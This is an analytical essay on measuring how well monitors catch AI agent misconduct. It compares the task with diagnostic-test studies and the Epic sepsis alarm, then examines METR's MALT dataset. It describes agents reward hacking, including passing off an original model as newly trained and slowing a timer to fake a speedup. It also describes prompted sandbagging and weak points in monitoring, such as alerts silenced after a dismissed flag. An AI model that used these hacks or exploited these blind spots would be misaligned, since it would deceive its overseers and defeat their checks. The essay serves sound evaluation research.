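Even a study of ordinary patients can go wrong if doctors check mainly those with a positive result. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, call this partial verification bias and class it separately from spectrum bias. The check may be surgery or an unpleasant scan, so doctors have good reason to spare people who seem well. But any disease among those people goes uncounted, which makes recall look too high. If doctors check only positives, measured recall is 100% no matter how many cases the test misses. Similarly, when a company monitors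 agents in daily use, as OpenAI does with its own coding agents, any misbehavior in unreviewed episodes goes uncounted.

*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. The method takes the share of checked negatives who have the disease, assumes the same share among the unchecked negatives, and rebuilds the full table of results. It does the same for positives if some of those went unchecked.

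In a made-up example, a monitor reads 10,000 episodes and flags 200. Reviewers check all 200 flagged episodes and 490 of the 9,800 unflagged ones.

| | Checked and bad | Checked and good | Not checked | Estimated bad | Estimated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 0 | 80 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 488 | 9,310 | 40 | 9,760 |

Among the checked episodes, the monitor caught 80 of 82 bad ones, a recall of 98%, and flagged 120 of 608 good ones, a false positive rate of 20%. But only 490 of the 9,800 unflagged episodes were checked, and 2 of those were bad. If the same share of all 9,800 were bad, the monitor missed 40 bad episodes. Recall is then 80 of 120, or 67%, and the false positive rate is 120 of 9,880, or 1.2%. The uncorrected figures greatly overstated both recall and the false positive rate.

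Precision is 40% before and after the correction, because it depends only on flagged episodes. Alonzo gives a medical example in which precision is 47% whether it is calculated from all patients or only from those whose disease status doctors verified. The diagnostic odds ratio also stays the same, at 163, because the correction multiplies the numbers of missed bad episodes and correctly cleared good ones by the same factor. This may be why neither of the two large comparisons found a consistent effect of partial verification, as Rutjes and colleagues themselves suggested.

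The corrected recall is also very uncertain because it depends on two bad episodes. A 95% interval for the share of unflagged episodes that are bad gives a recall between about 36% and 94% (own calculation). Reviewers could narrow this range by checking more unflagged episodes with scores just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be most common, but they would then have to correct for each band of scores separately.

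However many episodes reviewers check, they have to choose them within each band at random, or at least in a way unrelated to whether the episode is bad. If they instead opened 490 unflagged episodes because users had complained about them, they might find 20 bad ones. The correction would then estimate 400 misses and a recall of 17%, even if the true number of misses was 40 (own calculation).

Jaeschke and colleagues describe a lung-scan study whose data can illustrate this error. It tested whether a scan could detect blood clots in the lungs, and used angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels, to settle the diagnosis. Among patients with the two least suspicious scan results, 293 had a conclusive angiogram, and 44 of those had a clot. Another 150 had no angiogram or an unclear one. Doctors followed these 150 patients for a year without treating them, and none developed signs of a clot.

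If a positive scan means one of the two more suspicious results, the scan caught 207 of 251 known clots, or 82%. The Begg and Greenes correction would have assigned about 19 clots to the 150 unchecked patients and lowered recall to 77% (own calculations). The follow-up suggests this would have been wrong. Doctors had probably left the patients who seemed least ill unchecked, so these patients were healthier than checked patients with the same scan result. Some of the unchecked patients may also have had small clots that cleared without treatment.

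The follow-up did change the false positive rate. Adding the 150 patients to those without clots lowered it from 48% to 37% (own calculation).

Using a milder check for negatives has its own risk, as the Australian CEA study shows. Stevens and colleagues examined 21 people who had raised CEA but still seemed well after four years, and found two hidden cancers. Counting those as hits would raise recall from 25% to 31% (own calculation), but the same examination might have found hidden cancers among the 912 people with normal CEA, which would lower recall.

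### Why researchers still start with clear cases

For a rare disease, a study of ordinary patients can be impractically large. To estimate a true positive rate of 80% to within ten percentage points, researchers need about 60 people with the disease. If one person in 1,000 has it, they would have to test about 60,000 people and establish whether each one has the disease. A case-control study needs 60 people with the disease and perhaps as many without it (own calculations).

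Sackett and Haynes defend such studies as a first step because they are quick and fairly cheap, and a bad result saves the cost of a larger trial. They see no harm in these studies as long as nobody claims the test is ready for the clinic. *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, 2005) also argues that an extreme range of patients can help early on, but that a study of how a test performs in practice should use patients who closely resemble those seen in ordinary care.

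Li and colleagues' work shows how an inexpensive early study can reveal a weak test before a larger trial. They measured CEA in stool as well as blood, because some researchers had hoped the stool test would be more sensitive. They compared 80 patients with known bowel cancer with 100 people whose colonoscopies had found no tumours or polyps. Even on this favourable comparison, stool CEA had an AUC of only 0.62 with one way of preparing the samples and 0.57 with another, so there is little reason to try it on thousands of ordinary patients.

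A case-control study can also use realistic cases. Thomas and colleagues tested blood from only 100 women, drawn from samples that 50,640 women had given during a screening trial. The 40 women with cancer had seemed well when they gave blood, as people at a screening clinic do. Someone testing an AI monitor could take bad and good episodes from the stored logs of ordinary work, but the bad ones would be hard to find. Most bowel cancers eventually cause symptoms and reach a cancer registry, but if an AI doctors a test and nobody notices, the episode may never be recorded as misbehavior.

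## A hospital sepsis alarm scored by prediction and by hospital stay

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and the risk of death rises with each hour of delay in treatment. Hundreds of American hospitals watch for it with the Epic Sepsis Model, a program from Epic Systems, which also makes their electronic records software. The program scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Each score is a prediction and corresponds to a monitor's score for one action, while the hospital stay corresponds to the episode.

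### Eight patients per case, or 109

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a large outside test of the program in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The program's AUC was 0.63 when scored by stay. Epic's information sheet had listed an AUC of at least 0.76, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

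With the threshold at 6, the program raised an alert in 18% of stays. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports that it caught 33% of the sepsis cases, with a specificity of 83% and a precision of 12%. Staff who examined each patient once, at the first alert, would therefore examine about eight patients for every one with sepsis (own calculation). Both of these summaries give 15 instead, which doesn't fit a precision of 12%. If staff examined patients at every alert, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would need 109 examinations per case.

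The figure of 109 differs from the figure of 8 in two ways. It includes each time staff return to the same patient while the score stays high. It also counts an alert as correct only if sepsis follows within four hours, so an alert ten hours before sepsis is false, though it would be correct if the unit were the stay.

Neither number measures how often an alert would have helped. The program flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics within three hours of onset, or one for every 38 stays with an alert (own calculation). Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 sepsis patients the program missed got antibiotics in time. These figures imply that the program flagged about 39% of the sepsis patients whom doctors treated in time, but only 21% of those whom they treated late. It also flagged 17% of stays without sepsis (own calculations), so the patients who most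 needed an alert were only slightly more likely to get one than patients who never had sepsis.

### Alerts that follow the doctor

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied this problem in 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They gave each stay its highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved that time earlier.

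| Scores used | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before any order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate blood tests, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis stays, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal definition. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at noon and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The program uses antibiotics as an input, so its score jumps above the threshold at 12:15, and the patient meets the definition at 12:55. A tester who counts every score up to 12:55 records a correct alert 40 minutes before sepsis, although the doctor acted before the program did.

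The AUC dropped to 0.53 when only scores from before the blood culture order counted, and to 0.61 with the fluids order as the cutoff. Kamran and colleagues suggest that doctors may order cultures when they already strongly suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, one of the team, said in a news release that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*).

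The program's use of doctors' suspicion explains only part of its drop in AUC. The team also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they counted only scores from before the first order. That drop was 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's program, so more than half of the program's drop may come from having to predict earlier with less data.

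The 0.47 also probably understates the program's performance. The published recall and precision imply that the program flagged about a fifth of the stays without sepsis at all three cut-offs (own calculation), so the comparison seems to include scores up to discharge for those stays. Their median length was 86 hours. Patients with sepsis met the definition after a median of five hours, and often had an order before that. The comparison therefore sets the highest score from several days for patients without sepsis against the highest from a few hours for patients with it, and a longer period gives more chances of a high score.

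In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues measured how much this matters for a different model, using 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin. They matched each patient without sepsis to one who developed it and cut off both records at the same time after admission. The AUC of each stay's highest score rose by 0.08. An increase of that size would bring Epic's program to 0.55, which is still poor.

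Someone testing an AI monitor can make the same mistake by leaving a user's complaint about a doctored test in the log that the monitor reads. The monitor then gets credit for detecting misconduct that the user had already found. *StepShield*'s early intervention rate guards against a related error by requiring the flag to come soon after the misconduct.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected to the 2021 study's threshold and to the lack of local tuning. The company said, in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while ordinary doctors and nurses should use a higher one. But 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and the AUC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would also miss even more cases than the two thirds the program already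 missed. EHRIntelligence describes a study in which higher thresholds reduced false alarms but left too many cases undetected and made late detection worse.

Epic also said the program would likely have found the 183 patients, whom others might have missed. The researchers had cited the same 183 as a sign of failure, because they were only 7% of the sepsis cases. These patients justify the program only if a hospital is willing to check 38 patients to find each one.

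The argument over definitions is harder to settle. Epic developed the program using billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss cases. But the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the team thought Epic's analysis used a different definition and timing, not that it was wrong.

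In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of the program on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The AUC by stay was 0.94 under SEP-1, the definition behind American hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which researchers commonly use, and 0.85 under a definition designed for public-health surveillance. But precision was highest under Sepsis-3 at every threshold. 5,832 visits met the Sepsis-3 definition and only 2,366 met SEP-1, so the base rate was more than twice as high under Sepsis-3.

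Epic's point about tuning has better support. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research on more than 800,000 patient encounters in which the program did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital therefore can't assume another hospital's results will hold for its own patients.

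Epic answered Kamran and colleagues by citing published evidence that the program had helped patients. Dutta and colleagues discuss one such study, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts. That study used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and compared those from before and after the change. If the alerts led doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would have fallen even without better treatment.

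### A new version with several AUCs

Epic released version 2 in 2022, with a different type of model that hospitals can retrain on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 stays at four health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the program caught 60% of sepsis stays.

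| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC by stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC by stay, before doctors' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| AUC by prediction, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| AUC by prediction, sepsis at any later time in the stay | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Alerts to examine per true one, within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
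| Alerts to examine per true one, any later time | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The AUCs differ because each is the share of pairs in which the positive case scores higher, and the two rows use different pairs. Scoring by stay compares a patient who developed sepsis with one who didn't, using each patient's highest score. Scoring by prediction compares a single score from within four hours of sepsis with one from outside that window. This puts every earlier score from a sepsis patient in the "good" group, even if the patient was already ill and scoring high the day before.

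Widening the window to the rest of the stay moves those earlier scores back into the "bad" group. The AUC falls further, because the program has to recognise sepsis that may be days away. But precision improves, with the number of alerts per true one falling from between 24 and 69 to between 4 and 8, because many more alerts count as correct.

Scoring by prediction also gives more weight to long stays. At one score every 15 minutes, a patient who stays ten days contributes 960 scores, the same total as 48 patients who each spend five hours in the emergency department (own calculation). Do and colleagues offset this by giving each score from a long stay less weight.

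The gap between the two methods was much wider in Boston. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 on 31,951 stays and found an AUC of 0.86 by stay and 0.62 by prediction. The model gave six false alerts for every true one when scored by stay, and 24 when scored by prediction.

One likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour after admission and averaged them. In their data, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours. In the first two hours, 13.6% of scores were above the threshold, compared with under 3% later. An AUC that pools all hours is higher when the program gives high scores to new arrivals, who are the most likely to develop sepsis soon. An hour-by-hour AUC compares new arrivals only with each other. The Boston hospitals also used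 the program without retraining it.

Tuttle and colleagues also criticise the AUC by stay. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score in the whole stay. They write that the result "does not correspond to any coherent clinical decision problem". It also leaves out false alarms from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay, which staff would still have had to respond to.

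Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. In the table, cutting off the scores at the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order lowers the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03. Version 1 did worse on the same patients, with AUCs by stay between 0.65 and 0.84.

Dutta and colleagues' evidence on this point is weaker than it looks. They found no drop in AUC under Sepsis-3 when they kept only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order. But they had dated the onset of sepsis under that definition from the culture or the antibiotics, so this can have removed few scores. The AUC fell slightly under SEP-1, which dates onset from signs of illness. Cutting off the scores at the first lactate order lowered the Sepsis-3 AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure that depends on the base rate rose at the same time, so this cutoff probably also changed which patients were in the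 comparison.

The results in the table exclude patients who met the definition of sepsis before a usable score existed. Wong and colleagues left them out because version 2's scores are unreliable in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses lowers recall there from 60% to 42% (own calculation). Sepsis-3 also requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis no doctor treated counts as not having sepsis.

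### Thirty high scores in ten days

Suppose a patient stays ten days and the program scores them every 15 minutes. Of the 960 scores, 30 are above the threshold: ten in a row on day two, 12 on day five and eight on day nine. The hospital silences repeat alerts for eight hours after each alert, so staff receive three. The table counts these scores for a patient who never develops sepsis and for one whose sepsis begins three hours after the first high score on day nine (own calculations from invented numbers).

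| Way of counting | No sepsis | Sepsis on day nine |
|---|---|---|
| By prediction, with a four-hour window | 30 false | 8 true, 22 false |
| By alert, after silencing, with a four-hour window | 3 false | 1 true, 2 false |
| By stay | 1 false | 1 true |

For the patient with sepsis, precision is 27% by prediction, 33% by alert and 100% by stay. Recall by prediction is 50%, because eight of the 16 scores in the last four hours were high. Under a rule that counts any earlier alert, the stay would be a hit even if the score had been high only on day two, a week too early to help.

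The number of alerts depends on how the high scores are spaced. Thirty high scores in a row would last less than eight hours and produce one alert. If the thirty were spread evenly over the ten days, they would come eight hours apart, and silencing would remove none of them.

Silencing can also hide correct warnings. Suppose one of the high scores from day five came instead five hours before the sepsis. It would trigger an alert and silence the program until three hours after onset, so staff would receive none of the eight correct warnings. With a four-hour window, all three alerts would count as false and the program would have missed the case. With an eight-hour window, the last alert would count as correct, and a nurse who examined the patient then might well have caught the sepsis early.

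Something like this may have happened in Tuttle and colleagues' data. When they silenced the program for eight hours after each alert, its AUC by prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, suppressed later alerts. Part of the fall may therefore come from how they scored the silenced hours, since a doctor who had already answered one alert might have been watching the patient closely.

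Silencing repeat alarms reduces the workload. When Do and colleagues set their model to catch 80% of cases in Berlin, it raised 0.55 alarms an hour for patients without sepsis, or about 13 a day. Silencing repeats for four hours cut this to 0.14 an hour, or about three a day. For patients with sepsis, the rate fell from 0.74 to 0.18 an hour. Sepsis patients set off alarms 1.35 times as often as other patients before silencing and 1.29 times as often afterwards (own calculations), so an alarm was no better a sign of sepsis than before. Wong and colleagues likewise found that silencing alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number but left precision low.

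A company takes a larger risk if it silences its AI monitor for the rest of an episode after a reviewer dismisses one flag. If the agent tampers with a test later in that episode, no reviewer will get an alert.

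## METR's MALT dataset: how the good and bad episodes were chosen

The hospitals that tested Epic's program could take every stay in a period and count the patients who developed sepsis. People who test AI monitors can rarely do this, because misconduct is uncommon and nobody has labelled most of the logs. They have to search for bad episodes or produce them on purpose, and then choose good episodes to compare them with.

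METR did both for MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset it released in October 2025. METR measures what AI agents can do by giving them software and research tasks, and an agent that cheats or holds back distorts the measurement. METR already used language models to monitor for this behavior, but had no labelled examples to test the monitors on. MALT contains 10,919 episodes, from 21 models working on 403 tasks.

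### Searching for misconduct and prompting it

MALT covers two main kinds of misconduct, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting the scoring or ignoring the rules instead of doing the task. In one run, an agent that was supposed to make a training script faster linked to the original model and presented it as the newly trained one. Sandbagging means that an agent deliberately does worse than it could, for example by planting an error in its own code.

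| Group | Episodes | How METR chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted misconduct | 171 | Searched existing runs, then reviewed each one |
| Prompted misconduct | 1,505 | Told a model to sandbag or do something similar |
| Reviewed benign | 1,014 | Had people check that nothing was wrong |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | Found no sign of misconduct, but did not review them by hand |

METR looked for reward hacks by checking runs with odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and using a model to help classify transcripts. It lists 103 examples of reward hacking, which come from 98 separate runs (own calculation from METR's summary table), because five runs are labeled as both bypassing constraints and ignoring instructions and count twice.

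METR's search found no unprompted examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made the runs too easy to recognise. METR therefore had a second model change phrases such as "I'm supposed to sabotage" to "I want to sabotage". It put the reasoning from ordinary runs through the same process, so that signs of editing would not reveal which runs had been prompted.

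Both methods favour misconduct that is easy to see, much as the early CEA study favoured advanced cancers. METR says its prompted examples are often obvious. The search for reward hacks also tends to miss the ones a monitor would miss, because both have trouble finding a hack that produces a plausible score and no telltale words. Suppose the searched runs contained 150 hacks and METR found 98 of them. If a monitor caught 87% of those 98 but only 40% of the other 52, its recall across all 150 hacks would be 71% (own calculation from invented numbers).

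*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* describes the same danger in filtering synthetic examples. A filter that resembles the monitor removes the cases that both fail to recognise. The researchers reduced this problem by giving the filter the misbehaving agent's instructions, so it only had to confirm that the agent had followed them. This isn't possible with unprompted misconduct, where nobody knows in advance what to look for.

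### Scoring long runs in pieces

METR's monitors read each transcript in chunks, and every chunk starts with the transcript's first five messages to explain the task. The monitor gives each chunk a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. The best monitors reached an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best recall was 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging. GPT-5 was the best monitor overall.

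METR does not say how it combines the chunk scores into one score per episode. If it takes the highest score, a 5% false positive rate for ten-chunk episodes requires a rate of about 0.5% per chunk, assuming independent errors. If it takes the average, an episode with a blatant cheat in one of its ten chunks could get a score of 1 (own calculations).

The monitors also rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. If the episode score is the highest chunk score, many episodes will be tied, and there may be no threshold that flags exactly 5% of the good ones. A tester can still find the recall at 5% by drawing a line between two neighbouring points on the curve, but reviewers could only reproduce that figure by choosing at random among tied episodes.

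Monitors missed some obvious misbehavior. One agent had to make a piece of code run faster. It replaced the clock with one that ran a thousand times slower, so the scoring program would record a much shorter running time. A monitor based on o4-mini gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with the timing.

The figures are also imprecise because they are based on only 98 reward hacks. A recall of 87% has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92% if the runs are independent (own calculation), and a wider one if several hacks come from the same task.

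### Identifying the model instead of the misconduct

METR's main results use only reviewed episodes, so METR can be fairly confident in the labels. But the good and bad episodes come largely from different models. The table gives the number of episodes from each model, counted from METR's summary.

| Agent's model | Reward hacks | Prompted misconduct | Reviewed benign | Presumed benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
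| Claude Opus 4 | 15 | 0 | 504 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 0 | 484 | 2 |
| o3 | 44 | 0 | 1 | 293 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 1,505 | 0 | 1,801 |
| All others | 27 | 0 | 25 | 6,131 |

Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 produced 988 of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs. A rule that flagged every run by any other model would catch 72% of the reward hacks, with a false positive rate of 2.6%. Its AUC would be 0.85 without using any information about what the agents did, which is within METR's 95% range for the o4-mini monitor (0.79 to 0.89). For sandbagging, a rule that flagged every run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet would catch all 1,505 prompted runs and flag none of the reviewed benign ones (own calculations).

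Whether a run includes written reasoning is almost as good a clue. The reasoning is missing from 53 of the 98 reward hacks but only two of the reviewed benign runs.

METR's monitors were less able to exploit these clues than trained monitors would be. METR gave them a description of cheating but no labelled examples, so they could not learn that runs by o3 were usually bad. METR also gave the sandbagging monitor the name of the model that produced each run, which made no difference.

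A monitor trained on labelled runs can learn such shortcuts. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples from six datasets, including MALT. On new prompts from those datasets, its AUC rose from 0.78 to almost 1. They then repeated the training six times, each time leaving out a different dataset and testing on it. The average AUC rose only from 0.86 to 0.90, and the AUC on one dataset fell from 0.87 to 0.73. The model had evidently learned a lot that applied only to the datasets it had seen, though some of that may have been real differences in how agents cheat.

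A model's style can still affect an untrained monitor's scores. For example, if a monitor gives higher scores to terse runs and o3 writes tersely, the monitor's AUC on MALT will be too high. If it gives higher scores to the two Claude models' style, its AUC will be too low. METR could check for this by running the monitors on the presumed benign runs by o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the monitors flagged far more than 5% of those runs, after allowing for mislabelled ones, style would probably be part of the reason.

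A tester can also calculate the AUC separately for each model. In MALT, this would mean comparing Claude Opus 4's 15 hacks with its 504 benign runs, and Claude Sonnet 4's 12 hacks with its 484 benign runs. But that leaves only 27 hacks, so the error bar would be nearly twice as wide (own calculation). It would help more if people reviewed a hundred of o3's presumed benign runs, because that would make o3's 44 hacks usable too.

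The task can also be a clue, since some tasks are easier to cheat on than others. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) controls for both in a set of 173,561 coding runs, all from one model, Qwen3-8B. For each of the 239 test problems, out of 315, that had both honest and cheating runs, it calculates an AUC using only the runs on that problem, then averages the results. A monitor that only recognises which problems are easier to cheat on would score 0.5. Matched pairs, such as those in *StepShield*, make the comparison stricter still.

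### Misconduct of the wrong kind

When METR tested monitors for reward hacking, it compared reward hacks with benign runs and left out every run with another kind of misbehaviour. It did the same for sandbagging. METR was mainly interested in whether monitors could tell misbehaviour from entirely benign work, and less in whether they could tell one kind of misbehaviour from another. It reports in an appendix that monitors perform worse when the other runs are put back, especially for reward hacking. The extra runs cause more false positives because monitors asked to find reward hacking also flag runs that resemble sandbagging.

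There are 1,578 such runs for the reward-hacking test, more than all the reviewed benign ones. If a monitor flagged 30% of them and 5% of the benign runs, its false positive rate over the two groups combined would be 20% (own calculation, with the 30% invented). Reviewers might not see the flags on these runs as mistakes, since an agent that sabotages its work deserves attention whatever the monitor was looking for. The false positive rate with these runs included measures whether the monitor can identify the type of misbehavior, while the rate without them measures whether it can tell one type from honest work.

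The excluded runs also include 28 in which an agent wrote known answers into its code, a behaviour METR labels separately (own count). *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a test of coding agents on contest problems, counts any solution with hardcoded test answers as reward hacking. If METR put these runs back among the good ones, a monitor that flagged one would be right by *EvilGenie*'s definition and wrong by METR's.

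Quan and colleagues re-scored part of MALT with a much broader definition of reward hacking and counted 286 runs, including runs labelled as sabotage. MALT has only 126 runs with the other labels they used, so at least 160 of the 286 must be prompted sabotage by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (own calculation). They tried to match each bad run with a benign run of the same task and model. Their description suggests that they used only reviewed benign runs. If so, they can't have matched the sabotage runs this way, because no reviewed benign runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

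They also left out transcripts over 32,000 tokens, which removed about a third of the bad runs and a fifth of the benign ones (own calculation). They tested six monitors, but one became unavailable before they could run it on MALT. Of the remaining five, four did worse on MALT and TRACE, another set of long runs in which agents use tools, than on the other four datasets. Those four monitors had AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90 on MALT and TRACE and between 0.91 and 0.98 on the rest. The fifth, GPT-5 Nano, did better on MALT and TRACE. These figures aren't directly comparable with METR's 0.96, because the monitors, the bad runs and the way of reading the transcripts were all different.

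The comparison also shows that mixing datasets can raise or lower a monitor's AUC. An AUC over the whole mixture includes pairs in which the bad run comes from one dataset and the good run from another. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the best monitor, scored 0.96 on the mixture and averaged 0.94 when each dataset was scored separately. GPT-5 Nano scored 0.82 on the mixture and averaged 0.86 on the separate datasets.

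### Bad runs among the good ones

The 8,229 presumed benign runs would give a more precise false positive rate than the 1,014 reviewed ones, and they come from a wider range of models. But METR estimates that about 6% of the presumed benign runs are mislabeled. That is about 490, five times the number of known reward hacks (own calculation).

Some of those may involve other misbehaviour, such as giving up early. If all were reward hacks, a monitor that caught 87% of both known and unrecognised hacks and wrongly flagged 5% of the truly benign runs would flag 85 known hacks, 430 unrecognised ones and 387 benign runs. A tester who trusted the labels would calculate its precision as 9%, although 57% of the flags would be correct (own calculations).

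AUC would fall only slightly, from 0.96 to 0.93, because 94% of the runs labelled good would actually be good. Recall at a 5% false positive rate would fall much further, from 87% to about 75%. The unrecognised hacks get high scores, so they would use up most of the 5% allowed for false alarms, and the threshold would have to rise until the monitor flagged only about 0.5% of the truly benign runs (own calculations, assuming that scores follow bell curves fitted to METR's two figures). A few wrong labels among the good runs matter more when the permitted false positive rate is stricter.

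A definition of misconduct can also put bad behaviour in the good group. MALT labels a run as bad if the agent attempts something wrong, whether or not it succeeds. If only successful cheating counted, a run in which an agent deletes a failing test but another test still fails would be labelled good. Jiang and colleagues found that, on problems where agents could edit the tests, monitors trained with that narrower definition had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65 when asked to detect attempts. At the lower end, they gave most cheating attempts lower scores than honest runs. Monitors trained to recognise attempts had AUCs between 0.96 and 1.00.

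*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* takes a third approach. The researchers gave agents a secret harmful job alongside their ordinary one, and discarded the run if a check showed that the agent hadn't completed the secret job. This removed about 49% of the runs with a secret job. Discarding these runs keeps doubtful labels out of both groups, but a monitor in use would still have to score runs where the agent tries to do harm and fails.

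### The part of the curve that reviewers can use

METR chose a false positive rate of 5% because its staff have time to review roughly that share of runs during an evaluation. AUC averages recall over all false positive rates, and 95% of that range is too high for METR to use.

Two hypothetical monitors, both with METR's best AUC of 0.96, show how misleading AUC can be. Monitor A scores 92% of bad runs above every good run, and scores the other 8% at random. Monitor B scores every bad run above 92% of good runs, but can't distinguish bad runs from the most suspicious-looking 8% of good runs.

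| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Recall at an FPR of 5% | 92% | 62.5% |
| Recall at an FPR of 1% | 92% | 12.5% |
| Partial AUC, FPR up to 20% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Partial AUC, FPR up to 5% | 0.92 | 0.31 |

These are own calculations. Partial AUC, in the last two rows, uses only the area under the curve from a false positive rate of 0 up to a chosen limit c, divided by c:

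partial AUC = (area under the curve from 0 to c) / c.

It is the average recall over the false positive rates that the tester cares about. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores c/2.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* uses this measure with a limit of 20%, at which guessing scores 0.1. Scheming means secretly pursuing one's own goal while appearing to cooperate. The researchers expect scheming to be rare and warn that false alarms could overwhelm reviewers. They call 20% a pragmatic limit, chosen mainly to exclude the useless part of the curve. The best monitors they selected scored 0.85 and 0.87.

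A 20% limit on the false positive rate is too high for the use they describe. Three quarters of the range from 0 to 20% lies above METR's 5%. If one run in 100 is bad, fewer than 5% of the runs flagged at a false positive rate of 20% are bad, even if the monitor catches every bad run. Monitor B scores 0.80 by this measure, not far below the paper's best monitors, but it misses seven out of eight bad runs at a false positive rate of 1%.

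The researchers considered a measure that gives more weight to very low false positive rates, but rejected it as too noisy on small samples and too dependent on its starting point. Their test set could have supported a stricter limit, though, because half of its 7,500 runs were good, so a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to about 38 runs. MALT's reviewed set has only 1,014 benign runs, so a rate of 5% corresponds to 51 runs, 1% to ten and 0.1% to one. Even a monitor that flagged none of them could still have an actual false positive rate of up to 0.3% (own calculations).

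Recall at one fixed false positive rate is easier to interpret than partial AUC, because it describes a threshold that someone could set. But a few runs can change the result, since it depends on a single point on the curve, and it suits only organisations that can review about that many false positives. METR's 87% recall is of limited use to a company that can check only one run in 200. Reporting recall at several false positive rates, with the number of good runs used to estimate each rate, would be useful to more readers.

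### From MALT to new runs

METR warns that the share of bad runs in MALT does not indicate how often agents misbehave. The table shows the results METR's best reward-hacking monitor, with 87% recall and a 5% false positive rate, would produce at different base rates (own calculations).

| Share of runs with reward hacking | Correct flags per 10,000 runs | False flags per 10,000 runs | Precision |
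|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8%, as in METR's reviewed test set | 767 | 456 | 63% |
| 2.3% | 200 | 489 | 29% |
| 1% | 87 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 1.7% |

Counting METR's 103 labels as separate runs would change the first precision to 64%.

The 2.3% comes from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which 18 of 789 runs contained reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues report that the monitor missed 16.7% of these hacks and had a false positive rate of 4.6%. This means it caught 15 hacks and raised about 35 false alarms. Its precision was therefore 30% (own calculation), almost exactly the precision expected from the MALT figures.

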